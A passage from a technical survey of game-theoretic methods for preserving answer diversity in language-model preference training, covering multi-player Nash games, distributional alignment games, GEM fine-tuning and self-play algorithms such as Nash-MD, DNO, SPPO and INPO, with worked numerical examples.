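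This happens because the model makes a separate random draw for how much the user likes each copy. In Cai and Zheng's example, A and B are responses whose appeal is equally uncertain. Two copies of A beat one B two thirds of the time if each copy gets its own draw, but only half the time if both copies share one. Separate draws may be reasonable for two different essays of similar quality, but they make little sense for the same text shown twice, because a user who dislikes it once will probably dislike it again.

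The k/(k+1) guarantee therefore doesn't ensure diversity by itself. The equilibrium keeps several answers when people differ in lasting ways and the data capture those differences, which ordinary pairwise comparisons may not do.

More generally, the game needs data on which response people choose from a set of k + 1. With such data, the three-player game can distinguish the previous section's two populations, even though both are tied on every pair of answers. It gives A and C half each when people hold two opposite rankings. When all six rankings are equally common, it has an equilibrium that gives each answer a third.

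Some annotation projects already collect richer data. Charikar and colleagues cite one in which labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time. They also suggest asking people only for their best and worst choices in a set, which takes less effort than a full ranking. The multi-player game's payoff uses only the best choice, which developers lose if they keep only overall pairwise percentages.

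### Independent samples or a planned set

The policy in the multi-player game draws its k responses independently, so it sometimes repeats an answer. A model that chose its responses together could avoid this. In the 60/40 example with k = 2, such a model could always offer one A and one B, and every user would find their favourite. Under the equilibrium policy, only 72% of users do.

Charikar and colleagues give a less obvious example in which many answers are arranged in a ring. Each person likes a different answer best and ranks the others in order around the ring. A random pair of answers from opposite sides beats any single rival about 75% of the time. Two independent samples from one policy can guarantee a win only two thirds of the time, because the two answers may be close together on the ring.

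Cai and Zheng show that a policy over sets can also guarantee k/(k+1), and they use examples with equal rewards and random rankings to prove that it cannot guarantee more in general. They still prefer independent samples for practical reasons. With 1,000 possible responses and k = 5, a policy over sets must choose among up to 10^15 lists. Training it as a game requires separate models for the two players, because one gives k responses and the other gives one. Independent samples also let a developer generate all k responses in parallel.

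Voting theorists have studied a related problem in which the set is fixed instead of random. A Condorcet winning set is a group of candidates such that no majority of voters prefers the same outsider to every member of the group. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Vetta and colleagues, 2024) proves that every election has such a set with at most six members, however many candidates and voters there are. *A few good choices* (2025) lowers the limit to five. Some elections need at least three.

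Choosing the set of candidates at random gives a stronger guarantee on average. In some elections, for every fixed set of k candidates, there is an outside candidate whom nearly 2/(k+1) of voters prefer to every member of the set. If the set is drawn at random from a suitable distribution, then on average at most 1/(k+1) of voters prefer any given outside candidate to every member. But each user sees only one draw, which may be much worse than the average.

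### Rivals that also give several responses

A rival model could also give several responses, say ℓ of them, chosen in any way. Each beats all k samples from π* with probability at most 1/(k + 1), so the chance that at least one does is at most ℓ/(k + 1). Cai and Zheng conclude that the samples from π* win at least (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k + 1) of the time. With twice as many responses as the rival, π* therefore wins more than half the time.

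A better guarantee can be proved when the rival also draws its responses independently from one policy. Some policy then wins at least k/(k + ℓ) of the time, though it may depend on ℓ and so need not be the π* from the original game. With four responses against two, the guarantee rises from 60% to 67%.

The proof again starts with both sides using the same policy. The user's favourite is equally likely to be any of the k + ℓ responses, so it comes from the model with probability k/(k + ℓ). Cai and Zheng use a minimax theorem to extend this to a rival with a different policy. The theorem applies because the model's win rate is concave in its own policy and convex in the rival's. For a given user and rival response, the model loses only if all k of its samples lose to that response. If each sample loses with probability z, the model wins with probability 1 − z^k, which is concave in z.

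This result holds whether ties count as wins for the model or are broken fairly. The rate k/(k + ℓ) is the best possible against independent samples, but the best rate against rivals who can plan their set is still unknown for ℓ greater than one.

These results hold even if people have very different tastes and how much each person likes a response varies randomly. But they assume that a response's appeal does not depend on the other responses shown with it. The model therefore does not cover someone who likes an answer less after seeing a better-written alternative, or who gives up when faced with ten long essays.

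### A multi-player game that averages over opponents

Adding players does not always help minorities. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, also train a policy against several opponents, but they describe the goal as a high average preference probability against them. Without a KL penalty, a player with k opponents earns

(1/k) × Σ P(π_i ≻ π_j),

where the sum runs over the opponents.

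If two opponents both answer A in the 60/40 example, answering A earns an average of 0.5 and answering B earns 0.4. The second opponent doesn't change these scores, because the game scores each comparison separately. In Cai and Zheng's game, a player must beat both opponents at once, so answering A earns only 1/3, while answering B still earns 0.4.

Cai and Zheng point out that the NLHF policy is always a symmetric equilibrium of the averaged game. If every opponent uses it, no policy can beat any of them more than half the time, so no policy's average win rate can exceed one half. When there is a Condorcet winner, it is therefore an equilibrium for all players to give that one answer, however many players there are.

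Wu and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the payoff. Their formal objective compares one response with the whole group of opposing responses, but their description and update rule use the average of separate comparisons. The group version would not necessarily preserve diversity either, because under the single-reward Plackett-Luce model they use to introduce it, the answer with the highest reward does best against every group.

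These conclusions apply to the game with identical players and no KL penalty. Wu and colleagues include a penalty, and the opponents in their game can be earlier versions of the model or policies trained with different reward models. A later section covers their experiments and how regularisation affects diversity.

### Who chooses among the responses?

Cai and Zheng describe a training algorithm but leave experiments with language models to future work, so the evidence for their game consists of theorems and small worked examples. Even if training finds the equilibrium, the system still needs a way to pick the best of the k responses. Cai and Zheng assume that either the user chooses or a smaller model predicts the user's choice from personal features and past interactions. They acknowledge that users may not want to read many responses and that automatic selectors make mistakes.

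In the 60/40 example, the benefit to users depends on how well the selector chooses. At k = 3, the equilibrium policy gives both answers in 65% of cases, and a perfect selector gives 86% of users their favourite. A random selector gives only 54% of users their favourite, which is worse than the 60% from a model that always answers A. To beat that model, the selector must choose correctly at least 61% of the time when both answers are available. Always choosing A would be right only 60% of the time, so the selector needs some information about the individual user.

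*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) presents UserAlign, a method that learns a user's preferences by asking them to compare pairs of responses from a ready-made pool, then chooses a response from that pool. It can't choose a response outside the pool, so it would benefit from a policy that produces varied answers. It also treats each prompt separately. Reusing what it learned from earlier prompts would reduce the number of comparisons, which matters if a user has to make them for every prompt.

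*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that research on serving diverse values often evaluates a set of responses, while users usually see one response at a time, in a conversation that depends on what they have already said. A user who wants B has a 20% chance of getting it in one reply from the k = 2 equilibrium policy. Asking again with the same prompt gives another independent sample, so a patient user can collect the k responses one by one. But if the user replies "I'd prefer a different approach", the next response comes from a new prompt, and its quality depends on how well the model uses that information.

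## How can a game against an auxiliary distribution spread the answers?

In the preference games so far, every player gives responses and people choose among them. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) studies a game in which the policy's opponent instead chooses an auxiliary distribution over possible answers. This distribution sets the policy's reward for each answer. If rare answers earn the highest rewards, the policy does best by spreading its probability across more answers.

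### Reasoning traces and final answers

A model that solves a problem step by step writes a reasoning trace y, which ends in a final answer z. A function E extracts the answer from the trace. Many traces can lead to the same answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum:

ν(z) = Σ π(y), over all traces y with E(y) = z.

If the only traces that end in "12" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the model answers 12 with probability 0.6. The policy should minimise

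R(ν) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is a penalty that depends only on the distribution of final answers. R must be convex, which means that mixing two distributions never gives a higher penalty than the average of their separate penalties.

Because R ignores wording, the model can't lower the penalty by paraphrasing. The KL penalty still applies to whole traces, which keeps the text close to the reference model's. This is an advantage over rewarding entropy across all strings, which made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues. This advantage depends on a good extraction function E, because if E treated every garbled response as a new answer, garbled text would count as diversity.

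Nobody can list all the traces that lead to an answer, so developers can't calculate ν(z) or its gradient exactly. The game replaces the penalty with a reward for each answer, which ordinary reinforcement learning can use.

### From a penalty to an opponent

The conversion relies on Fenchel duality, a standard result about convex functions. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines, so its height at any point is the height of the highest tangent there. In symbols,

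R(ν) = max_u [Σ ν(z)u(z) − R*(u)], where R*(u) = max_ν [Σ ν(z)u(z) − R(ν)].

The numbers u(z) set the slope of the tangent, and R*(u) sets its height. Suppose there are two answers and the penalty is negative entropy, Σ ν(z) log ν(z). The tangent at a 75/25 split has slopes log 0.75 and log 0.25, and at that split the tangent and the curve both equal −0.56. At an even split, the tangent is −0.84, below the curve's −0.69.

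We can read u(z) as a charge that the policy pays for giving answer z. The opponent picks the charges to make the policy's total cost as high as possible, and R*(u) is a fee that it pays for them. Raising every charge by the same amount raises the fee by that amount, so only differences between charges matter. Mohri and colleagues can therefore write any set of charges as a probability distribution q, with u(z) = −β log q(z). An answer with a high q has a low charge. The game becomes

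min_π max_q { β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β · E[log q(E(y))] − R*(−β log q) }.

Mohri and colleagues prove that the policy that solves this game also solves the original problem. For any given policy, the opponent's best charges make the last two terms equal R(ν), by duality, so the policy is still minimising the original objective. They also show that for a fixed q, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · q(E(y)).

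The opponent changes how often each answer appears, but traces that lead to the same answer keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

The game is thus a way to solve an optimisation problem, and any diversity comes from the penalty the developer chose. With a different penalty, the same game would concentrate the answers. In Cai and Zheng's multi-player game, minority answers survive because some people prefer them, but in the game against an auxiliary distribution, people's preferences matter only if the developer includes a reward based on them.

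### Standard reinforcement learning as a special case

If the goal is only to maximise a reward r(z), the penalty is −Σ ν(z)r(z), which is linear in ν. A linear function's only tangent is itself, so the opponent's only useful move is u(z) = −r(z), whatever the policy does. This fixes q(z) ∝ exp(r(z)/β), and the policy's best reply is the standard RLHF optimum, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β).

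Because a curved penalty has a different tangent at each point, the opponent's best per-answer penalties depend on how often the policy gives each answer. The rewards therefore change during training.

### Rewarding rare answers

To encourage diversity, the penalty is negative entropy with a weight λ, or −λH = λ Σ ν(z) log ν(z), where H is entropy. The paper writes −H in one place and λH in another. The sign must be negative because the policy minimises the penalty, and minimising λH would push the policy towards a single answer.

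The opponent's best charge for each answer is the slope of the penalty, λ(log ν(z) + 1). The constant makes no difference, and the policy's reward is the negative of the charge:

reward(z) = −λ log ν(z).

This is the inverse-frequency reward, which gives 0.69λ to an answer the policy produces half the time and 4.6λ to one it produces 1% of the time. Mohri and colleagues obtain the same reward by differentiating the entropy directly, so in this case the game explains the reward but isn't needed to derive it.

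They also suggest a bounded alternative, which penalises the chance that two samples give the same answer, Σ ν(z)². With a weight of λ/2, the slope is λν(z), and adding a constant gives

reward(z) = λ(1 − ν(z)).

This reward never exceeds λ, however rare the answer is.

A third option replaces entropy with a divergence from a distribution Q that the developer chooses. The reward is proportional to log Q(z) − log ν(z), which is positive for any answer that appears less often than Q specifies. If the divergence is weighted heavily enough, this game could produce a 60/40 split. The impossibility theorem of Shi and colleagues doesn't apply because it covers games that use only preference probabilities, and this game also uses Q, which requires the developer to know the right proportions in advance.

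### How far do the answers spread?

The exact relation to RLHF follows from a short derivation, which is not in the paper. Suppose the policy maximises the average reward plus λ times the entropy of its answers, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The divergence splits into one part for the answers and another for the traces within each answer. Nothing else in the objective depends on the traces within an answer, so the second part is zero at the optimum. If ν_ref(z) is the reference model's probability of answer z, what remains to be maximised is

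Σ ν(z) · [r(z) + β log ν_ref(z) − (λ + β) log ν(z)].

Solving this in the same way as the RLHF objective gives

ν(z) ∝ ν_ref(z)^(β/(λ+β)) · exp(r(z)/(λ+β)).

Setting λ = 0 gives RLHF. A positive λ divides the rewards by a larger number, which weakens the preference for the top answer, and raises the reference probabilities to a power below one, which makes them more even. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* derives the same formula for whole responses without a game, by weighting the two parts of the KL penalty separately.

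Suppose answers A and B have equal rewards, and the reference model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. RLHF keeps this split at any β. With λ = β, the formula takes the square root of the 9 to 1 odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75% A and 25% B.

We can check this against the game. When the policy gives A 75% of the time, the opponent's best distribution is proportional to 1/ν, which is 25% for A and 75% for B. The policy's best reply to that distribution has odds of (0.9 × 0.25) to (0.1 × 0.75), or 3 to 1, which is 75% for A again, so neither player gains by changing.

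Reaching this equilibrium is harder than checking it. If the players take turns making exact best replies, they don't converge in this example, although Mohri and colleagues state that this procedure does. If the policy starts at 90/10, the opponent replies with 10/90 and the policy moves to 50/50. The opponent then replies with 50/50, the policy returns to 90/10, and the cycle repeats forever. If λ is larger than β, the swings grow. Training in small steps avoids the problem.

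The entropy term also offsets the sharpening caused by a small β. If people prefer A to B by 60% to 40%, β = 0.1, and the reference model gives both answers equally often, RLHF produces A 98% of the time. Adding the entropy term with λ = 0.1 lowers A's share to 88%, and λ = 0.9 lowers it to 60%, which matches the preferences exactly. If the reference model instead gives A 90% of the time, λ = 0.9 leaves A at 65%, because some of the reference model's bias remains.

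The bounded reward flattens the distribution less than the inverse-frequency reward does. With equal rewards, a 90/10 reference model and λ = β, a numerical solution gives about 82% and 18%. The two rewards differ much more for very rare answers. If the reference model gives B once in a million samples, the inverse-frequency reward raises it to about once in a thousand, while the bounded reward can multiply its odds by at most e, to less than three in a million. In practice, neither reward would make B more common, because training can reward an answer only after sampling it.

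### Counting answers in a group

During training, the true frequency of an answer is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from a group of samples. Suppose eight samples contain one answer six times and two other answers once each.

| Answer | Copies | −log(frequency) | 1 − frequency | Share of the other seven samples that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| B | 1 | 2.08 | 0.875 | 1 |
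| C | 1 | 2.08 | 0.875 | 1 |

The last column is the diversity score from DARLING, a method introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The score's formula is closer to the bounded reward than to the logarithmic one, which Mohri and colleagues credit to that paper. With K samples, the score is (1 − frequency) × K/(K − 1).

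The logarithmic reward looks much stronger in the table, but GRPO can remove the difference. Its standard form divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For this group, the advantages in all three columns then become −0.58 for each copy of A and 1.73 for B and C. The rewards lead to different updates only when a group contains at least three different frequencies. For example, if three answers appear 5, 2 and 1 times, their advantages after this division are −0.73, 0.82 and 2.00 with the logarithmic reward, and −0.76, 1.07 and 1.68 with the bounded reward.

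Small groups also introduce a systematic error, which Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) analyse in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, a follow-up from May 2026. If an answer has true probability p and appears X times in K samples, X/K is correct on average, but its logarithm is not. Ignoring samples in which the answer never appears, the average is approximately

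log p − (1 − p)/(2Kp).

With 16 samples, the error is about 0.03 for an answer with probability 0.5 and 0.28 for one with probability 0.1. The follow-up calls this an anti-exploration penalty because it lowers the reward of rare answers most. The error has this effect when the reward is +log q, as in games that reward agreement. The inverse-frequency reward has a minus sign, so the same error would make the reward for rare answers too high.

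However, the formula assumes that the count comes from a separate group. In GRPO, each response belongs to the group used to score it, so its answer appears at least once and the inverse-frequency reward can't exceed log K. For p = 0.1 and K = 16, the average reward is 1.97 instead of the correct 2.30. The reward for rare answers is therefore too low after all, but for a different reason.

The bounded reward avoids the problem because it is linear in the frequency. When a response is compared with a separate group, the reward averages exactly 1 − p. When the response counts itself, the average is (1 − p)(K − 1)/K, which shrinks every answer's reward by the same factor. DARLING's version compares a response only with the others, so it averages exactly 1 − p if the answers are sorted correctly.

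For developers who want to keep the logarithm, the follow-up replaces log(X/K) with a table of K + 1 numbers, one for each possible count. A linear program chooses the numbers before training so as to minimise the largest error in

p · E[reward] − β p log p

over all values of p. The factor p appears because an answer affects the policy's gradient in proportion to how often the policy gives it. It also removes the difficulty at zero, where log p is infinite but p log p is zero.

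Mohri and colleagues prove that the best table has a worst-case error of order 1/K², and that no estimate based on the same count can do better. For any table, the average reward is a polynomial in p of degree at most K, and no such polynomial can approximate p log p with a smaller order of error. A simpler fix, adding back the estimated error (1 − p)/(2Kp), works for common answers but fails for those with a probability near 1/K. The follow-up recommends the bounded reward for simple diversity goals and the table when the logarithm matters. The paper is theoretical, so its claim that the table makes training more stable is untested. The table also relies on the separate-group assumption and may not be exactly optimal when responses count themselves.

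### Rare answers can be wrong

There are usually far more wrong answers than right ones, and entropy treats every distinct answer alike. The earlier reference model gives a common good answer 57% of the time and a rare one 3%, and we assume that 400 different wrong answers share the remaining 40% equally. The table applies the formula above to this model. Where there is a quality reward, it is 1 for good answers and 0 for wrong ones.

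| Objective | Common good answer | Rare good answer | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 57% | 3% | 40% |
| Entropy only (λ = β) | 6% | 1% | 93% |
| Quality only (β = 0.1) | 95% | 5% | 0.003% |
| Quality and entropy (β = λ = 0.1) | 75% | 17% | 8% |

Without a quality reward, the policy becomes much worse than the reference model. With one, the rare good answer appears more than three times as often as under ordinary RLHF, but the policy also gives a wrong answer one time in twelve.

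The same conflict appears within a group. Suppose that in the 6, 1, 1 example, A and B are correct and C is wrong. If the algorithm adds λ times the inverse-frequency reward to the quality reward, C's total reward is higher than A's once λ exceeds 0.56. With the bounded reward, this happens only when λ exceeds 1.6.

DARLING multiplies quality by diversity instead of adding them. A scores 0.29, B scores 1, and C scores 0 however rare it is. Multiplying works only if a reward of zero is meaningful, as it is for a correctness check but not for a Bradley-Terry reward. If a bad response has a negative reward, multiplying by a small diversity score makes the reward less negative, so common bad responses score higher than rare ones.

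Li and colleagues tested DARLING on ordinary user prompts, using a reward model to score quality and a classifier to decide which responses had the same meaning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 distinct answers on NoveltyBench before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, the figures were 2.95, 2.31 and 4.26. DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's, so some of the gain may come from fitting the way the benchmark counts answers.

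The paper that introduced distributional alignment games has no comparable test. Its language-model experiments use another version of the game, which rewards a model for giving the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. Mohri and colleagues trained three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 3 to 9 percentage points. This supports using rewards based on groups of answers, but the training pushes models towards consistent answers, so the claim that the entropy version spreads a model's answers rests on the theorem.

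A developer who wanted varied solutions to problems like those in GSM8K would have to let z stand for the method instead of the final answer.

### GEM, a game for supervised fine-tuning

An auxiliary distribution can also help before preference training, when the model learns from example answers. Developers normally use the cross-entropy loss, which makes the example answers as likely as possible. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this suppresses plausible alternatives. If the example text is "I like coffee", training raises the probability of "coffee" after "I like" and lowers the probability of every other word, including "tea".

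Their method, GEM, is a game between the model f and an auxiliary distribution q. The model minimises

E_q[log f(y)] − E_p[log f(y)],

where p is the distribution of the example data. This makes the examples more likely and samples from q less likely. The auxiliary distribution maximises

E_q[log f(y)] + τ · H(q).

The paper writes τ as β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The best choice of q is proportional to f^(1/τ). When τ is below 1, q is a sharper version of the model's own distribution, so training takes probability mainly from alternatives that are already likely and less from rare ones.

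Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the one in the training example. Cross-entropy changes their logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. With τ = 0.7, the setting used in the experiments, GEM changes them in proportion to about −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. The rarest token's logit falls a little over half as much as it does under cross-entropy.

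If every response has some probability in the data, Li and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is q = p and f ∝ p^τ. If 90% of the examples use one answer and 10% use another, the model should therefore give them about 82% and 18% of the time. The same distribution minimises

KL(f ‖ p) − γ · H(f), with γ = 1/τ − 1.

This is called reverse KL because the average is over the model's responses instead of the data. Minimising it directly would require knowing log p for each response, but developers have only samples from p. The game avoids this requirement, and it needs no second network because q has a simple formula. The result also matches the flattened-reference formula when rewards are equal, λ/β = γ, and the data replaces the reference model.

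The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiments. A training set often has just one response to a prompt, and a distribution that puts all its probability on that response doesn't change when raised to the power τ. Any diversity that survives then must come from gentler updates, limited training, or learning from similar prompts with different answers.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on responses written by other language models.

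| Measurement | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's outputs | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Coding problems solved within 100 attempts | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Coding score, direct generation | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Chat score, direct generation | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Average drop across six general benchmarks | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

When a reward model chose the best of 32 chat responses, GEM's win rate against GPT-4 was also 3.1 points higher. The paper's introduction gives larger gains, of 5 points in chat and 8 in coding. In both tasks, GEM needed about half as many samples as cross-entropy training to reach the same performance. The coding result is good evidence that the extra samples contain useful alternatives, because a program checks each solution. The rise in entropy is weaker evidence, since it may partly reflect differences in wording.

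These experiments cover fine-tuning and don't measure how much of the diversity would survive preference training. If both answers had equal rewards, RLHF would preserve the 82/18 split in the example. But if people preferred the common answer by 60% to 40%, RLHF at β = 0.1 would raise that answer's share to 99.6%, compared with 99.8% if fine-tuning had left the split at 90/10.

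## How are these games trained, and what does regularisation do to diversity?

Researchers usually train these games by self-play, in which the model's opponent is a copy of itself. Training starts from the reference model and repeats four steps:

1. Draw several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare the responses in pairs with a preference model.
3. Average each response's results to estimate its win rate against the current policy.
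4. Adjust the model so that responses with high win rates become more likely.

The ideal version of step 4 is the multiplicative weights update:

π_new(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π)).

Here P(y ≻ π) is the response's win rate against the current policy, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the current policy in the 60/40 example gives A with probability p. Against this policy, A wins 0.6 − 0.1p of the time and B wins 0.5 − 0.1p, so A's win rate is always 0.1 higher. With η = 1, each update therefore multiplies the odds of A by e^0.1, or about 1.11. From an even start, A's share reaches 73% after ten updates and 99% after fifty. Further updates keep raising it towards 100%, the equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

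### The regularised equilibrium

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where τ is the penalty's coefficient. The last term pays the first player when its opponent moves away from the reference model, which keeps the game constant-sum. The reason for the penalty was reliability more than diversity: a preference model may be most accurate on responses like those the reference model gives.

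To find the equilibrium, hold the opponent's policy π′ fixed. The last term is then a constant, and P(π ≻ π′) is the average of P(y ≻ π′) over the first player's responses. This is the RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward, so its solution has the same form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ).

At equilibrium both players use the same policy, which gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

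The policy appears on both sides of this equation, so solving it for many responses requires numerical methods. Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one solution. An exact tie between two answers therefore no longer leaves their probabilities undetermined, and the ratio between them stays the same as in the reference model.

With two answers, A's win rate always exceeds B's by A's preference probability minus one half. In the 60/40 example this lead is 0.1, so the odds of A are e^(0.1/τ) times the reference odds. With a uniform reference model and τ = 0.1, A appears 73% of the time, compared with 98% under RLHF at β = 0.1.

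This comparison overstates how well the game preserves diversity, because β and τ are on different scales. RLHF divides a reward gap of 0.41 by β, while the game divides a win-rate gap of 0.1 by τ. When two answers are closely matched, the reward gap is about four times the win-rate gap, so τ = 0.025 has roughly the same effect as β = 0.1 and also gives A a 98% share. The table shows A's share for a uniform reference model, calculated from the two formulas.

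| People who prefer A | RLHF, β = 1 | Game, τ = 1 | Game, τ = 0.25 | RLHF, β = 0.1 | Game, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 60% | 98% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 83% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 99% | 99% | 62% | 88% | over 99.9% | 99% |

At τ = 0.25 the game matches RLHF at β = 1 in the first row but gives A less often in the other two. This is because a win rate can't exceed one, while a Bradley-Terry reward gap can grow without limit as agreement approaches 100%. With two answers, the gap in win rates is at most one half, so at τ = 1 the policy would give B 38% of the time even if nobody preferred it.

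The spread in a regularised game therefore comes from the penalty and the shape of the payoff, and it doesn't track how many people want each answer. Reproducing a 60/40 split in the population requires τ ≈ 0.25, while a 99/1 split requires τ ≈ 0.11, so training on many prompts with one coefficient will flatten some preferences too much and sharpen others. The reference model's bias also survives, as in RLHF. If the reference gives A only 10% of the time, the 60/40 game at τ = 0.1 ends with A at 23%.

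### When a stronger penalty reduces diversity

Weakening the penalty narrows the policy in the 60/40 example, but in a cycle it can broaden it. The next table gives numerical solutions of the equilibrium equation for the first section's three-way cycle, with a reference model that gives A, B and C 80%, 10% and 10% of the time.

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (very large τ) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
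| τ = 0.1 | 63% | 7% | 30% |
| τ = 0.01 | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| No penalty | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Reward maximisation with a KL penalty would leave this split at 80/10/10 for every β, because the three answers have equal average win rates. The game instead moves towards an even mixture as the penalty shrinks. Regularisation therefore helps diversity on a given prompt only when the reference model is broader than the unregularised equilibrium. This will often be the case, since a single answer often beats all the others.

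### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that take small steps away from the current solution. Before each update, Nash-MD blends the current policy with the reference model:

π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

This is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of log-probabilities. The blend serves as both the opponent and the starting point for the update:

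π_new(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

Suppose τ = 0.1 and η = 1, so the reference model has a weight of 0.1. If the current policy in the 60/40 example gives A 90% of the time and the reference model is uniform, the blend gives A 87.8% of the time. The preference for A then raises this to 88.9%, slightly below the original 90%. If the policy instead gives A half the time, the update makes A more likely. The effects of the reference model and the preference cancel at 73%, the regularised equilibrium. Starting from 50%, the policy reaches 66% after ten updates and 73% after fifty. Without the penalty, it reaches 99% after fifty.

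In this example, ten updates without a penalty produce the same policy as fifty with one. Stopping early can therefore act as a regulariser, so a model's diversity after a short run is only weak evidence that the equilibrium is diverse.

The convergence theorem for Nash-MD applies to an idealised learner that stores a separate probability for every response and knows all the win rates exactly. If the step size shrinks on a set schedule, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.1, this bound takes about 80,000 updates to fall to 0.01. The bound is for the worst case, and the two-answer example converges far faster.

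For real language models, Munos and colleagues use a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD with an adjustable mixing weight. With a weight of 0, the model plays against its current policy, as in ordinary self-play, and with a weight of 1 it plays against the reference model. They trained models to summarise text and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. With a weight of 0.125, Nash-MD beat ordinary self-play 59% of the time and an RLHF model 60% of the time. A model trained only against the reference beat the RLHF model 15% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF isn't a fair test, because Nash-MD depends on a preference model and RLHF on a reward model. These results are win rates, which don't show how the training affects diversity.

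### Three other self-play methods

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces small reinforcement-learning steps with large batches. It samples many responses from the current policy, uses GPT-4 to judge them, and keeps only pairs with a clear difference in quality. Some of the responses in these pairs come from GPT-4 itself. DNO then trains the policy with a DPO-style loss that raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and repeats the process with the new policy.

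This raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo of Orca-2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user instructions. GPT-4 supplied the judgements and some of the examples, so part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) adjusts each response separately. It uses least squares to fit

log(π_new(y)/π(y)) ≈ η · (P(y ≻ π) − 1/2).

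A response that beats the current policy 70% of the time should gain 0.2η in log-probability, and one that wins 30% of the time should lose the same amount. The constant 1/2 subtracted from the win rate replaces a normalising term that would otherwise require a sum over all responses.

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) compares responses in pairs, as DNO does, but brings back the original reference model. Each update starts from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, as in Nash-MD, but the opponent is the current policy alone. INPO also avoids estimating win rates, because when both responses in a pair come from the current policy, fitting the gap between winner and loser to a fixed constant has the same solution as fitting it to the difference in their win rates. Wu and colleagues use this result in their own multi-player method.

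| Method | Opponent | What the loss adjusts | Pull towards the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Blend of current policy and reference | Each response's probability | Yes |
| DNO | Current policy, with some teacher responses | Gap between winner and loser | No |
| SPPO | Current policy | Each response's probability | No |
| INPO | Current policy | Gap between winner and loser | Yes |

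The last column matters most for diversity. In the 60/40 example, the target policy for DNO and SPPO always answers A, while the target for Nash-MD and INPO is the regularised mixture.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) object in *RSPO* that when training uses pairs rather than single responses, a loss based on the gap between winner and loser can improve without the winner becoming more likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses that training never sampled, which might be good alternatives or nonsense.

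### The last checkpoint and the average checkpoint

Guarantees that self-play converges come in two kinds. Last-iterate convergence means that the policy at the end of training approaches the equilibrium. Average-iterate convergence is weaker because only the mixture of all the policies from training has to approach the equilibrium, while the individual policies may keep changing forever. Rosset and colleagues prove average-iterate convergence for DNO, and Munos and colleagues note that this weaker kind is typical of methods without special safeguards.

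Suppose self-play on the cycle starts without a penalty, with A at 80% and B and C at 10% each. C becomes more common first because it beats A, then B rises because it beats C, and then A recovers because it beats B. The three win rates always add up to 1.5, so the gains and losses in log-probability cancel. With very small steps, this keeps the product of the three probabilities constant, and each answer in turn climbs to 80%, with the other two at 10%. With larger steps, the swings grow.

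Over a full rotation, each answer appears a third of the time on average, as it does at the equilibrium. But a developer who keeps only the final checkpoint may get a model that gives one answer 80% of the time, with the favoured answer depending on when training stopped. To use the average, the developer would have to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each response. Munos and colleagues consider this impractical for large models.

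Averaging the checkpoints' parameters takes fewer resources, but the resulting network only approximates the mixture. Munos and colleagues tested two averaging speeds in a method where the opponent uses averaged parameters. The averaged model beat its own last checkpoint 66% of the time with the slower averaging and 48% of the time with the faster.

A KL penalty makes last-iterate convergence easier to prove because it damps the rotation. Tang and colleagues show that if η is no larger than τ, each update shrinks the distance to the regularised equilibrium by a factor of at least 1 + ητ. When both are 0.1, the distance halves about every 70 updates. The proof again assumes exact updates and a policy that can represent any distribution.

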